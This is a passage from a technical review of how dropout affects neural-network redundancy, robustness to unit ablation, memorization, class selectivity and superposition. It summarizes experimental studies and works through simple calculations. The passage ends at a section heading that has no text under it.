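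Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019) also studied random labels in *Frivolous Units*. They called a unit redundant if a weighted sum of other units in its layer could reproduce its activity, and prunable if removing it barely changed the network's outputs. Both kinds became more common as networks grew wider. In two types of convolutional network trained on random CIFAR-10 labels, doubling the width more than doubled the number of redundant units. Memorizing networks can therefore be highly redundant, as the first step of the copying argument requires.

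However, dropout had only modest effects on these trends, which is some evidence against the idea that it is a major source of copies. This evidence is indirect, because the study mainly measured how redundancy changes with width and did not compare ablation curves around the training dropout rate. Its definition of redundancy is also broader than copying. For example, a unit that equals the sum of two others counts as redundant, even though it cannot replace either of them.

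Casper and colleagues also showed that copies do not guarantee robustness. Suppose two units always have the same activity u, and the next layer needs to receive u. Outgoing weights of 0.5 and 0.5 achieve this, but so do weights of 5 and −4. With equal weights, removing one unit halves the signal. With weights of 5 and −4, it leaves either 5u or −4u, which is much worse than losing the signal entirely. Dropout strongly discourages these unequal weights. At a rate of 0.5 and with u = 1, their linear penalty is 41, compared with 0.5 for equal weights. A test of the copying argument would therefore need to examine both what the units respond to and how the next layer uses them.

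### Threshold or gradual decline

The claim that training encourages the minimum number of copies "and no more" is too strong if taken literally. In the linear model with squared error, every additional copy lowers the dropout penalty. With unlimited spare units, training should therefore keep adding copies, and the network's robustness should extend well past the training dropout rate and then decline gradually.

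The claim is a better approximation for classifiers. Once all copies have large weights, the remaining penalty in the two-class case is about p^k × ln 2, so each new copy multiplies it by p. Going from three copies to four reduces the loss by about 0.013 at a dropout rate of 0.3, but by only 0.0006 at a rate of 0.1. The benefit of another copy soon becomes smaller than the benefit of using the layer's units for something else. A memorizing network has many other uses for its units, because a unit that holds a spare copy can't store other labels. The number of copies should settle where adding one more would no longer reduce the loss more than these other uses would.

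On this reading, protection begins to decline at the training dropout rate, and how fast it declines depends on the size of the network and the amount of information to memorize. A wider network trained on the same random labels should add more copies and lose protection more slowly. The 2018 dropout experiment did not test this prediction because it used a single width. It also did not include the rates of up to 0.5 that the inventors of dropout recommended for hidden layers.

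Memorizing networks may also be fragile because they classify their examples by narrow margins, so that even a small disturbance can change the prediction. Arpit and colleagues found that after training on random labels, far more images lay so close to a boundary between classes that an imperceptible change to the pixels altered the prediction. They measured this on validation images, so it does not establish that the memorized training images also had narrow margins. But narrow margins would produce much the same ablation curves as a shortage of copies, and the 2018 experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

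### Layers, architecture and true labels

The MNIST ablation curves also combine layers that may behave differently. In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) trained small fully connected networks with several regularizers, including dropout, and ablated each hidden layer separately. Removing units generally did more damage in early layers than in later ones, which they attributed to greater redundancy in the later layers. In a network trained with weight decay on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, they could remove the 50 least informative of the 100 units in the second hidden layer with almost no loss. A curve that pools all layers could therefore start to fall because one layer has run out of redundant units while another still has many.

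It is also uncertain how far the result extends to convolutional networks, where ordinary dropout rarely removes a whole feature map. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reports that channel dropout at a rate of 0.5 in one convolutional layer spread class information over many units, so losing any one of them did less harm to the worst-affected class. This supports the first step of the argument for convolutional networks, but it does not show what happens when more than half the units are missing.

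There is good evidence that networks trained on true labels can develop redundancy without dropout. In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) kept random subsets of units in the last hidden layer and silenced the rest. In a fully connected network that sorted MNIST digits into odd and even, about 50 of the 512 units were enough for almost 100% training accuracy. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, about 100 of 512 were enough. The layer had split into groups of units, which they called clones, that carried the same information with independent noise.

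The clones appeared only in wide networks trained with weight decay until they made no errors on the training set. They did not appear on ImageNet, where even the widest network still misclassified about 8% of the training images. A network with clones can tolerate losing 80% or 90% of a layer even if it was trained without dropout. The true-label networks of the 2018 experiment may have been robust for a similar reason, which would explain why the dropout rate made so little difference to them. In more recent MNIST experiments, the limit for true labels was also far above the training rate. Pan, Aggarwal and Pixley (2026), in *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks*, found that networks trained at a dropout rate of 0.1 kept benefiting from additional training data until the evaluation dropout rate reached about 0.6.

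## How far the protection reaches on real labels

Networks trained on true labels can withstand losing a far larger share of their units than the dropout rate they trained with. The most systematic evidence comes from a March 2026 study by Pan and colleagues. They applied dropout to trained networks during evaluation and varied its rate independently of the training rate, to measure how well a network trained at one rate works with any other share of its units missing.

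### Different rates in training and evaluation

Pan and colleagues trained fully connected classifiers with 2 to 5 hidden layers, each 50 to 200 units wide, on 10,000 to 60,000 MNIST digits. They held back a tenth of the digits and stopped training once the loss on those had not improved for 20 epochs. For each setting, they averaged over 20 training runs and tested each trained network with 100 random masks.

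Their main measure was the loss on the 10,000 test digits, which depends on how much probability the network gives the correct answer. Accuracy is coarser, since it treats a digit recognized with 51% confidence the same as one recognized with 99%. For each pair of rates, they looked at how the test loss changed as the training set grew, and found three regimes:

- The loss falls with more data. This happens when both rates are low or moderate. The network learns, and what it learns survives the removal of units.
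- The loss rises with more data. This happens when the training rate is low and the evaluation rate is high. The intact network works well, but with so many units missing, further training data make its predictions worse.
- The loss stays flat. This happens at high training rates, where the network fails to learn however much data it gets.

The rising loss is the strangest of these results. It may occur because networks trained on more data make more confident predictions, so their mistakes add more to the loss once units are missing.

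Pan and colleagues treat the regimes as phases of matter and compare the boundary between falling and rising loss to a Berezinskii–Kosterlitz–Thouless transition, a phase change known from two-dimensional magnets. A more conventional transition fits their data about as well.

### Where the boundaries lie

For five training rates, Pan and colleagues estimated the evaluation rate at which the loss stops falling with more data and starts to rise:

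| Training rate | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on the evaluation rate | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Units remaining at the limit | 40% | 27% | 23% | 19% | 17% |

Increasing the training rate from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the limit by 13 percentage points, but increasing it further to 0.5 adds only 10 more. The margin of error is 2 percentage points for the limit at 0.1 and 3 to 4 for the others.

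The team also fixed the evaluation rate at 0.7 and varied the training rate. With more data, the loss rose at training rates below about 0.25, fell between 0.25 and 0.7, and barely changed above 0.7. The table suggests that a training rate just under 0.2 should be enough to withstand an evaluation rate of 0.7, which is lower than the observed threshold of about 0.25, but the margins of error account for most of the difference.

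More dropout therefore makes the network more robust, until the rate is so high that the network cannot learn. With a dropout rate of 0.7 during training, a layer of 50 units keeps an average of 15 active at each step. The noise in each unit's output has a standard deviation of about 1.5 times the unit's activity, compared with a third of the activity at a rate of 0.1. In a network with several hidden layers, each layer adds noise of this size.

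All three regimes appeared at every width and depth the team tried, but the boundaries between them shifted, so a figure such as 0.60 applies only to particular small networks on an easy data set. A network inside the limit may also have already lost a lot of accuracy. At a training rate of 0.1, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to the chance level of 10% too gradually for the team to locate the boundary from accuracy alone.

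### Comparison with the 2018 experiment

The limits that Pan and colleagues found seem consistent with the 2018 results of Morcos and colleagues, because Pan and colleagues used only true labels. In the 2018 study, protection ended near the training dropout rate in networks that had memorized corrupted labels, but networks trained on true labels were robust beyond their training dropout rates.

The studies differ on whether the dropout rate matters for true labels. Morcos and colleagues found similar robustness at training dropout rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, but the limit in the 2026 study rises from 0.60 to 0.77 over the same range. Several differences in method could explain the disagreement.

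The choice of measure matters because accuracy changes only when a prediction flips, so two networks can have similar ablation curves even if one is much less confident than the other. The trend in the loss is also a different test from the level of accuracy. A network that has lost a third of its accuracy may still do better if it trained on more data, so the 2026 limit can lie well beyond the point where an accuracy curve begins to fall.

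Morcos and colleagues also used training data instead of test data. This probably matters little for true MNIST labels, since networks usually do almost as well on new digits as on their training digits. But the 2026 method would need changes to test memorized labels, because even an intact network's test loss would not fall as it memorized more of them.

Rescaling could matter more. In the 2026 study, dropout at evaluation included the usual rescaling, which multiplies the activity of each remaining unit by 2.5 at a dropout rate of 0.6. Morcos and colleagues describe clamping units to zero but mention no rescaling. If they did not rescale, removing 60% of a layer would have reduced the average input to the next layer to about 40% of its usual size.

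This shrinkage can affect accuracy because real networks add a constant to each unit's total, and the constants keep their full size while the signal shrinks. With 60% of the units missing in each of two hidden layers, the signal reaching the output is about 16% of its usual size, so the constants can dominate. Without constants, a network of rectified units would keep its accuracy, because the shrinkage would multiply all the class scores by the same positive number and the highest would stay highest. The loss would still change, because smaller scores mean less confident predictions. The lack of rescaling may therefore have made the 2018 networks, including those with corrupted labels, look more fragile than the 2026 procedure would have.

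The networks also differed in size and training time. The 2018 dropout networks had 2,048 units per layer and trained for 5,000 epochs. Layers that wide may develop so much redundancy from the data alone that the dropout rate hardly matters, whereas a layer of 50 units may need dropout to develop redundancy. Memorization also tends to make networks fragile, and stopping training early, as Pan and colleagues did, limits it.

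Dropout masks vary more in narrow layers, but this can't explain a limit of 0.60. With 50 units and a training dropout rate of 0.1, about one mask in a hundred removes more than 20% of a layer, and a mask that removes 60% practically never occurs. The network can tolerate such losses although they didn't occur in training.

### Random and targeted removal

All of these limits apply to random removal. Dropout minimizes the average loss over random masks, so it does little to protect a network against losing a particular large set of units. Suppose a layer has ten units that matter more than the rest. At a dropout rate of 0.5, all ten are missing in one mask out of 1,024, and at a rate of 0.2, in about one out of ten million. If losing all ten raises the loss by 5, those masks add only about 0.005 to the average training loss at a rate of 0.5.

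Dropout discourages reliance on one or two important units much more strongly than reliance on a large group. At a rate of 0.5, it drops both units of any given pair in a quarter of all masks. Ordinary dropout should therefore protect a network against losing a few units, however important, but not necessarily against losing the most important 5% of a wide layer.

Targeted removal would do no more harm than random removal if all units were equally important. Linear networks reach this state under dropout, as Mianjy, Arora and Vidal proved, but classifiers apparently do not. In *Excitation Dropout* (2018), Zunino, Bargal and colleagues estimated each unit's share of a layer's total contribution to the correct answer. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with a dropout rate of 0.5 in a layer of 2,048 units. The largest share in that layer was about 1.1%, more than 20 times what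 each unit would have if all shares were equal.

### Dropping the most useful units

Excitation Dropout, the method that Zunino and colleagues proposed, removes the units that currently contribute most, which forces the network to find other routes to the same answer. It works as follows for each training image:

1. Run the image through the network as usual.
2. Assign a share of 1 to the correct class and pass it down through the layers. Each unit divides its share among the units that feed it through positive weights, in proportion to activity times weight, so the shares in every layer add up to 1.
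3. Draw a mask in which units with larger shares are more likely to be missing.
4. Run the image again from that layer upwards with the mask in place, and correct the weights as in ordinary training.

Let r be a unit's share divided by an equal share, and p the base dropout rate. In a wide layer, the unit's probability of removal is then approximately

p × r / (p × r + 1 − p)

At a base rate of 0.5, a unit that contributes an equal share is dropped with probability 0.5, a unit that contributes ten times that share is dropped with probability 0.91, and a unit that contributes nothing is never dropped. Because this probability levels off as a unit's share grows, the average fraction of units dropped cannot exceed the base rate. Any extra robustness must therefore come from which units the method drops rather than how many.

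The team compared this with ordinary dropout on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Caltech256 (photographs in 256 classes) and UCF101 (video frames of 101 human actions). The layer had 4,096 units for UCF101 and 2,048 for the others. In each pair of numbers below, the first is for ordinary dropout and the second for Excitation Dropout:

| | Active units per image | Largest share | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
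| CIFAR-10 | 1,194 / 1,325 | 1.1% / 0.3% | 80.1% / 81.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 453 / 943 | 1.1% / 0.5% | 50.4% / 52.0% |
| Caltech256 | 412 / 702 | 1.4% / 0.7% | 28.7% / 35.8% |
| UCF101 | 1,120 / 1,404 | 0.7% / 0.4% | 71.9% / 73.2% |

Excitation Dropout used more units and spread the evidence more evenly on all four data sets. The usage figures don't include networks trained without dropout, so they don't show how much ordinary dropout spreads the evidence.

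Zunino and colleagues then removed units from the trained networks in three orders: most relevant first, least relevant first, and at random. They tracked the probability the network gave to the correct class on test images, averaged over five trained models. This probability declined less steeply in networks trained with Excitation Dropout than in those trained with ordinary dropout or no dropout, on all four data sets and in all three orders.

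This is good evidence that ordinary dropout leaves room for more protection against targeted removal. But the targeted test ranked units by the same measure that Excitation Dropout uses in training, so another ranking might reveal weaknesses that this one doesn't. The team also measured targeted removal by the total share of evidence removed and random removal by the number of units, so it is hard to say how much worse targeted removal is. The curves show the probability of the correct class, so they don't directly give the loss of accuracy.

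In *Guided Dropout*, Keshari, Singh and Vatsa (2018) gave each unit a learned multiplier called its "strength" and dropped strong units so that weak ones would have to contribute. In a CIFAR-10 network with 8,192 units per hidden layer, they could remove almost 5,000 of the weakest units with minimal effect, while removing strong ones quickly reduced accuracy. Their best version dropped units at random from among the strong ones and reached 61.3% accuracy, compared with 59.9% for ordinary dropout. They did not ablate the networks trained this way, so the effect on robustness is unknown. *MaxDropout* (2020) describes a simpler variant that switches off the most active units in each hidden layer.

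### Dropping the least useful units

Engineers who prune a network remove the units they expect to need least. In *Learning Sparse Networks Using Targeted Dropout*, Gomez, Zhang and colleagues (2019) prepared networks for pruning by applying dropout only to the units with the smallest weights. They trained ResNet-32, a convolutional image classifier, on CIFAR-10, then pruned units in every layer except the last, starting with those with the smallest weights. Both dropout methods in the table dropped an average of 25% of units during training.

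| Units removed after training | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dropout | 93.7% | 90.1% | 80.3% | 59.9% | 12.6% | 10.7% |
| Ordinary dropout at 0.25 | 92.4% | 67.5% | 25.1% | 13.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Dropout at 0.5 on the weakest half | 92.2% | 92.0% | 91.6% | 91.3% | 88.4% | 26.6% |

Ordinary dropout made the network more fragile than no dropout, even when the share of units removed was well below the quarter dropped in training. Gomez and colleagues do not explain this. Ordinary dropout may have made units more equal in importance, leaving fewer that the network could spare. This can't be the whole explanation, because the network had trained with a quarter of its units missing. Pruning also removes the same units for every image without rescaling the rest, and small shifts in the size of the inputs may build up over some 30 layers. The table gives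 one figure per setting and doesn't show how much results vary between training runs.

With dropout on the weakest half of the units, the network kept nearly all its accuracy until half the units were removed, and then its accuracy collapsed. With a dropout rate of 0.9 on the weakest 75%, accuracy was 90.0% with 70% of units removed and 34.2% with 80% removed. In both cases, the protection ended once removal went beyond the units targeted in training, even though the labels were true. Networks trained on true labels therefore don't always have the wide margin that Pan and colleagues found on MNIST.

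Networks trained on harder tasks have fewer units to spare. When Gomez and colleagues removed 10% of the units from a larger residual network trained on ImageNet without dropout, its accuracy fell from 75.7% to 34.5%.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Few recent experiments compare networks trained with and without dropout under both random and targeted removal, and there is very little direct evidence for convolutional networks. In *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) compared targeted and random disturbance of individual weights instead of whole units, and they did not test the effect of dropout. On CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet, some ways of disturbing the largest 10% of weights lowered accuracy by 45–80%, compared with 3–7% for random weights. However, at most about a quarter of these large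 weights were among those that mattered most when removed one at a time. Size is therefore an unreliable guide to a weight's importance, and a targeted test that relies on it may understate the worst case.

*Two kinds of robustness are not the same* (2026) applies dropout to a detector's eight input sensors and measures performance by the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. Dropout training raised the area from 0.741 to 0.982 with four sensors missing, but only from 0.543 to 0.586 with seven missing. Training can't replace information that only the missing sensors supply, so the limit on protection may be stricter for sensors than for hidden units.

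In a very small network, dropout's protection failed with a smaller share of units missing than in training. Senysh and Bychkov (2025), in *Functional Stability of Software-Hardware Neural Network Implementation*, fitted a network with two hidden layers of ten units to synthetic data, using a dropout rate of 0.5. Disabling five of the 20 hidden units raised the error by 49%, compared with 437% without dropout. Disabling seven nearly tripled the dropout-trained network's error, although about ten had been missing at a typical training step. The paper's theoretical argument for a failure threshold of 15–20% is only a sketch, and its conclusion gives the increase in error from losing four to seven units as 10–30%, while its measurements show 30–180%.

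In *Shannon observables*, Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025) trained small MNIST networks with five hidden layers, three of which had five units each. In some networks, they silenced one random unit in one of those three layers at every training step. After training, they removed each unit of that layer individually. This lowered test accuracy by less than 0.3% on average, compared with 2.8–16.9% in networks trained without dropout. With all units intact, networks trained with and without dropout were about equally accurate.

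They also measured how the layer stored information about the digit. Vulnerability is the average number of units that are each essential to a piece of information, and redundancy is the average number of units that each supply it on their own. Dropout reduced vulnerability about a hundredfold, but increased redundancy only moderately, and only in the first of the three five-unit layers. A network can become less vulnerable without duplicating units. For example, if any two of three units together reveal the digit but no single unit does, the information survives the loss of any one unit.

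## What the extra copies cost: redundancy, polysemantic units and superposition

A network that stores the same information in several units has fewer units left for other information. Call any property of the input that a layer represents, such as the presence of whiskers, a feature. If each feature takes up k units of its own, a layer of n units can hold only n/k features. Dropout might therefore make a network more robust and also limit how much it can represent.

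The number of copies each feature needs depends on the dropout rate and on how often losing the feature is acceptable. At dropout rate p, a mask removes all k copies of a feature with probability p^k. To keep that probability at or below 1%, a layer needs two copies of each feature at a dropout rate of 0.1, three at 0.2, four at 0.3 and seven at 0.5. A layer of 64 units could then hold 32, 21, 16 or 9 features, respectively.

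### Sharing the backup

Separate copies are the simplest kind of redundancy, but they use more units than necessary. Suppose three units hold one feature each and a fourth outputs their sum. If the three activities are 2, 5 and 1, the fourth unit outputs 8. When the second unit is missing, the next layer can still compute its value as 8 − 2 − 1 = 5. Four units protect three features against the loss of any one unit, while separate copies would need six.

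This saving has drawbacks. The fourth unit is polysemantic, since its activity reflects three unrelated features. The next layer also has to detect which unit is missing and subtract the other two from the sum, whereas with copies it only needs to add up their signals. And if two of the first three units are missing, the sum isn't enough to recover either value.

Four units could divide up their work in several ways:

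| Arrangement | Features | Features per unit | Polysemantic units | Effect of losing any one unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit per feature | 4 | 1 | None | Removes one feature |
| Two copies of each feature | 2 | 0.5 | None | Removes nothing |
| Three features and their sum | 3 | 0.75 | One | Removes nothing if the next layer can work out the missing value |
| Six overlapping features | 6 | 1.5 | Most or all | Disturbs several features |

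Only the last arrangement is superposition, because it has more features than units. The third has a polysemantic unit, and the second is redundant but has no polysemantic units. Dropout could therefore increase some of these three properties while reducing others.

### The limit from coding theory

In *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, Marshall and Kirchner (2024) treat each layer as sending a message to the next, with dropout erasing part of it. They compare three codes. In the first, each feature has a single unit, so the network loses the feature when that unit drops out. The second, a dense superposition code, also loses information because it has no redundancy. The third, a redundant polysemantic code, represents each input by a pattern across many units, and the patterns differ enough that the surviving units can still identify the input.

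They proved that dropout reduces the amount of information a layer can carry to about 1 − p of its normal capacity. The proof has two parts:

1. No code can do better. Imagine a channel that marks each missing unit with a special symbol. It must be at least as good as dropout, since the receiver could always replace the marks with zeros. The capacity of this channel is exactly 1 − p of the original.
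2. Some code comes very close. If units never use zero as part of a message, every zero reveals a missing unit. A unit that can take 256 values gives up less than 0.1% of its capacity by avoiding one of them.

The best code is much more efficient than separate copies. If each feature needs the full capacity of one unit, the usable share of a layer is:

| Dropout rate | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
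| Separate copies, losing at most 1% of features | 50% | 33% | 25% | 14% |
| Theoretical limit for any code | 90% | 80% | 70% | 50% |

Error correction helps more in deeper networks. Without it, each dropout layer destroys a fraction p of the remaining capacity, so only about (1 − p)^N is left after N layers. At a dropout rate of 0.2, that is 33% after five layers. If every layer corrects the errors before passing on its output, the network can keep about 80% of its capacity at any depth.

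These are limits on the best possible code, and training may not find it. Rectified units also output zero for many inputs, so in an ordinary network a zero does not reliably indicate a missing unit. However, Marshall and Kirchner trained a very deep network to preserve its input under dropout and found that the information did not decay exponentially from layer to layer. This shows that networks can learn some error correction when the task requires it.

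Marshall and Kirchner also looked for redundancy in an image autoencoder, a network that compresses pictures and then reconstructs them. They measured how the variance in each layer's activity is divided among directions. If many units repeat the same information, a few directions account for most of the variance. Higher dropout rates generally concentrated the variance in this way, and the later layers showed the step-like pattern expected of an error-correcting code, though Marshall and Kirchner did not identify which code. The evidence is ambiguous because a layer that represented less about its input would also concentrate its variance in fewer directions.

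### Fewer features in small networks

If redundancy takes up capacity, networks trained with dropout should represent fewer features. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* tests this on three parity tasks, in each of which the network must determine whether four bits contain an odd number of ones. The networks had 16, 32, 64 or 128 hidden units, and the dropout rate ranged from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1.

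Counting features is difficult because they need not line up with units. The study uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activities from a larger set of candidate features, with only a few active at a time. The count then takes three steps:

1. Add up each candidate feature's activity over many inputs and divide by the total for all features. This gives its share, s_i.
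2. Compute the entropy of the shares, H = −Σ s_i ln s_i, which is higher when the activity is spread more evenly.
3. Take the exponential, F = e^H. This is the number of effective features.

Four features with equal shares give F = 4. If one has a share of 0.7 and the other three have 0.1 each, F is about 2.6, so weak or rare features count for less. The study's measure of superposition is F divided by the number of units. A single candidate feature can describe two units that always respond together, so the pair should count as one feature. Copying therefore lowers the ratio.

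As the dropout rate rose, the number of effective features fell steadily, by up to 50%. The decline was sharper in narrow networks than in wide ones, as one would expect if the features were competing for limited capacity.

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* offers an interpretation that reconciles the drop in superposition under dropout with Marshall and Kirchner's claim that dropout encourages polysemantic codes. Dropout spreads each feature over several units, which makes individual units more polysemantic but leaves room for fewer features in total, so superposition decreases. For example, suppose four units each represent one feature. If the layer instead represents two features, each as a different pattern across all four units, every unit becomes polysemantic, but the number of features per unit falls from 1 to 0.5.

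The experiment supports the second half of this account better than the first, because it counted features but did not measure how many features each unit responded to. The extra redundancy could also have come from copies in units that each respond to only one feature, rather than from polysemantic units.

A more basic problem is that accuracy fell along with the number of features, so some networks may have had fewer features because they had not learned the tasks properly. A network that never learns one of the three parities doesn't need features for it, whether or not it has extra copies of the features for the others. The study describes its findings on dropout as preliminary. It also states that the absolute counts depend on the settings of the sparse autoencoder, so only comparisons under the same settings are meaningful.

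### Which features lose their place

The interpretation relies on a theory of how features compete for room. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, assign each feature a capacity, which is the fraction of a dimension it has to itself. If w_i is the list of weights with which feature i feeds into the units, its capacity is

C_i = (w_i · w_i)² / Σ_j (w_i · w_j)²

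where the sum runs over all features, including i. A feature whose direction is at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1. Three equally strong features spaced 120 degrees apart in a layer of two units have a capacity of 1 / (1 + ¼ + ¼) = 2/3 each. The capacities can't add up to more than the number of units, and here they add up to exactly 2.

Training divides capacity so that a little more would reduce the loss by the same amount for every feature that shares dimensions. In the small model that Scherlis and colleagues solved exactly, the most important features each get a whole dimension, less important ones share dimensions, and the least important get no capacity. Sharing is worthwhile only if features are sparse enough that they are rarely present together and so seldom interfere.

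If dropout makes every feature take up more room, the least important features should disappear first. The theory does not explain why features are copied, because its model has no dropout. A feature that uses two identical units has a capacity of 1, the same as if it used one unit, and leaves the other direction in those two units empty. Without noise, the network could always reduce its loss by putting another feature there.

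### When dropout makes sharing harmful

Dropout can also discourage features from sharing units, even when there are enough units for each feature to have its own. Suppose a layer has two units whose activities can be negative. Feature A adds 1 to both units. Feature B adds 1 to the first and subtracts 1 from the second. The next layer computes A as half the sum of the two activities and B as half their difference. When neither unit is dropped, both results are exact. For example, if only feature A is present, both activities are 1, so the next layer gets 1 for A and 0 for B.

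At a dropout rate of 0.5, a mask that removes only the second unit changes the activities to 2 and 0. A still reads as 1 because it is spread over two units, but B now also reads as 1, even though it is absent. Dropout could not create this false signal if each feature had its own unit, although it could then remove A.

This trade-off appears in toy models of superposition, which are trained to compress a list of artificial features into a smaller number of units and then reconstruct it. In informal experiments with five features and two units, models without dropout represented all five features when the features were rare, by spacing their directions evenly like the corners of a pentagon. Models with a dropout rate of 0.4 never represented all five. At most, they paired features on the same unit, with one feature raising its activity and the other lowering it. Dropping that unit can erase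 both features, but the pair does not produce false signals in other units.

The dropout models' lower accuracy did not explain why they had less superposition. A model trained without dropout and stopped when it reached the same accuracy still had much more. The parity experiment lacks this control.

The effect depended on the data, however. When features were common and differed in importance, dropout slightly increased superposition. The models weakly represented less important features that they would otherwise have ignored. One suggested reason is that dropout already weakens the representation of every feature, so interference between them matters less. When all features were equally important, dropout only reduced superposition.

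### Evidence that redundancy rises

All of these accounts assume that dropout makes networks more redundant. Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2022) measured this most directly in *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*. They trained networks with two hidden layers of ten units at dropout rates of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The COPY task was to repeat the first of two input bits, and the XOR task was to report whether the bits differed.

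One study divided the information that pairs of units in a layer carried about the next layer into three kinds. Redundant information is available from either unit, unique information from only one, and synergistic information only from both together. Dropout significantly increased redundancy in the hidden layers on both tasks tested.

Proca and colleagues tested whether the redundancy gave any protection by removing units from the trained networks, starting with either the most or the least synergistic. The COPY networks trained with dropout kept working until more than half their units were gone. Dropout also made the XOR networks more robust, but they still failed quickly when the most synergistic units were removed first, so the extra redundancy did not replace the combinations of units that XOR requires.

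Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, came across redundancy while studying how units cluster. They trained 270 MNIST networks with 64-unit hidden layers under different kinds of regularization, including dropout at rates from 0.05 to 0.7, and discarded 21 that performed poorly. They grouped the units in each layer by similarity and scored how distinct the groups were. Dropout sharpened the groups more than weight decay or a penalty on the absolute size of the weights did, although they had expected it to blur the groups by spreading functions over many units.

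The number of groups hardly changed, so Lange and colleagues concluded that units within each group had become near-copies. The effect was strongest when they defined similarity by how units respond to inputs, and weaker when they defined it by how units influence the output. The two definitions often grouped units differently, so two units may respond alike without being interchangeable for the rest of the network. The measures also ignore sign, so two units with exactly opposite responses count as similar.

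Two earlier studies looked only at the weights. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) divides the units of a whole network into four groups and measures how much of their connection strength crosses between groups. A lower score means a cleaner division. Before measuring, the researchers removed 90% of the weights. Dropout at a rate of 0.5 reduced the average score from 2.00 to 1.84 on MNIST and from 1.88 to 1.73 on a set of clothing images. On CIFAR-10, the network failed to learn at that rate, so the researchers used 0.2, which reduced the score from 2.06 to 1.84.

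A follow-up paper, *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021), confirmed the effect in fully connected networks but found a less consistent pattern in convolutional ones. When a version of VGG-16, a convolutional image classifier, was trained on CIFAR-10, its units typically divided into groups no more cleanly than they would with randomly shuffled weights. The exceptions were networks trained with dropout, with or without weight decay, and then pruned.

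Clustering is weaker evidence of redundancy than similarity between units, because a group of strongly connected units can span several layers and do a single job without containing any copies. Clear groups can also appear without dropout. In the 2020 study, networks trained without dropout on 3,000 random images with random labels memorized the labels and developed clear groups, with an average score of 1.88. Networks trained with dropout failed to memorize the labels and scored 2.04. Clustering apparently depends on the network learning something, which dropout can prevent.

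### Evidence that it does not

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, found that dropout had almost no effect in a much larger network. They trained versions of ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, on ImageNet with dropout rates from 0.1 to 0.8 in the 2,048-unit layer just before the output. They then picked random subsets of these units, trained a new linear classifier on each, and compared its accuracy with that of one trained on the whole layer. The tests used four other data sets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, flowers and pets.

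An ordinary ResNet-50 was already highly redundant by this measure. A classifier could reach 90% of the full layer's accuracy with 10% of the units on CIFAR-10 or pets, 50% on CIFAR-100 and 80% on flowers. The losses in accuracy fell mainly on a few classes. The results were nearly the same at every dropout rate. Nanda and colleagues suggest that redundancy arises naturally in any layer that is wide enough. Redundancy decreased in versions with a narrower last layer, and when that layer had only eight units, a classifier needed about 90% of them to perform nearly as well as it did with the full layer.

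Nanda and colleagues' study differs from the others mainly in that it trained a new classifier for each subset. Their test shows whether the remaining units contain enough information for a classifier trained on them. Dropout prepares the network's existing next layer to cope with missing units, and it can do this partly by changing the outgoing weights, which the test discards. In Casper and colleagues' example, evening out the weights of 5 and −4 would make the network far more robust, but a new classifier trained on either of the two identical units would perform the same before and after.

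Width is another likely reason. A layer of 2,048 units may already have so much redundancy that dropout adds little. This fits the results for CIFAR-10 and pets, where the layer could do without nine out of ten units. It doesn't explain the results for flowers, where there was plenty of room for improvement.

The choice of test data may explain that case. Dropout encourages redundancy in features that help with the task the network was trained on, which was ImageNet classification. Details that distinguish one kind of flower from another may matter little for that task, so dropout would do little to make the network encode them redundantly.

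The size of the task relative to the network may also explain why Proca and colleagues found a significant rise in redundancy, while Gutknecht and colleagues found only a moderate one. Proca and colleagues' layers had ten units to produce a single bit, while Gutknecht and colleagues' had five to tell ten digits apart. The comparison is rough because the two studies define redundancy and apply dropout differently, but it fits the idea that a network makes copies only when it has more units than the task needs.

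## Whether dropout makes units less or more class-selective

Dropout encourages redundancy, which would protect a network against losing a unit. The network might build several selective units that each respond to the same class, or it might spread the evidence for each class over many unselective units that respond to a mixture of classes. Two experiments from 2018 gave opposite results. Channel dropout in a scene classifier left units with less influence on particular classes and fewer recognizable concepts. In a small network trained on artificial patterns, high dropout rates produced more units devoted to a single class.

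### Channel dropout in a scene classifier

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun, Bau and Torralba trained AlexNet on Places, a collection of 1.6 million photographs of 365 kinds of scene. AlexNet is an early image classifier with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. The baseline network had dropout in its first two fully connected layers. The comparison network also had channel dropout at a rate of 0.5 in the last convolutional layer, conv5, which removed about half of that layer's 256 feature maps at each training step. The experiment therefore measures the effect of adding dropout to conv5 in a network that already has dropout in other layers.

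Zhou and colleagues ablated one unit at a time and recorded the largest drop in accuracy on any of the 365 classes. In the baseline network, removing a single unit could sharply reduce accuracy on one class while barely changing overall accuracy. With channel dropout, the largest drop was much smaller for all the units in conv5. The dropout network's overall accuracy was 2% lower than the baseline's. Zhou and colleagues concluded that dropout had spread class-specific information across the layer.

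However, the largest class loss depends on how well the rest of the network compensates for a missing unit, as well as on what the unit responds to. A network trained with about 128 of 256 units missing should easily compensate for losing one. Channel dropout would therefore shrink the losses even if every unit stayed just as selective.

### Matching units to human concepts

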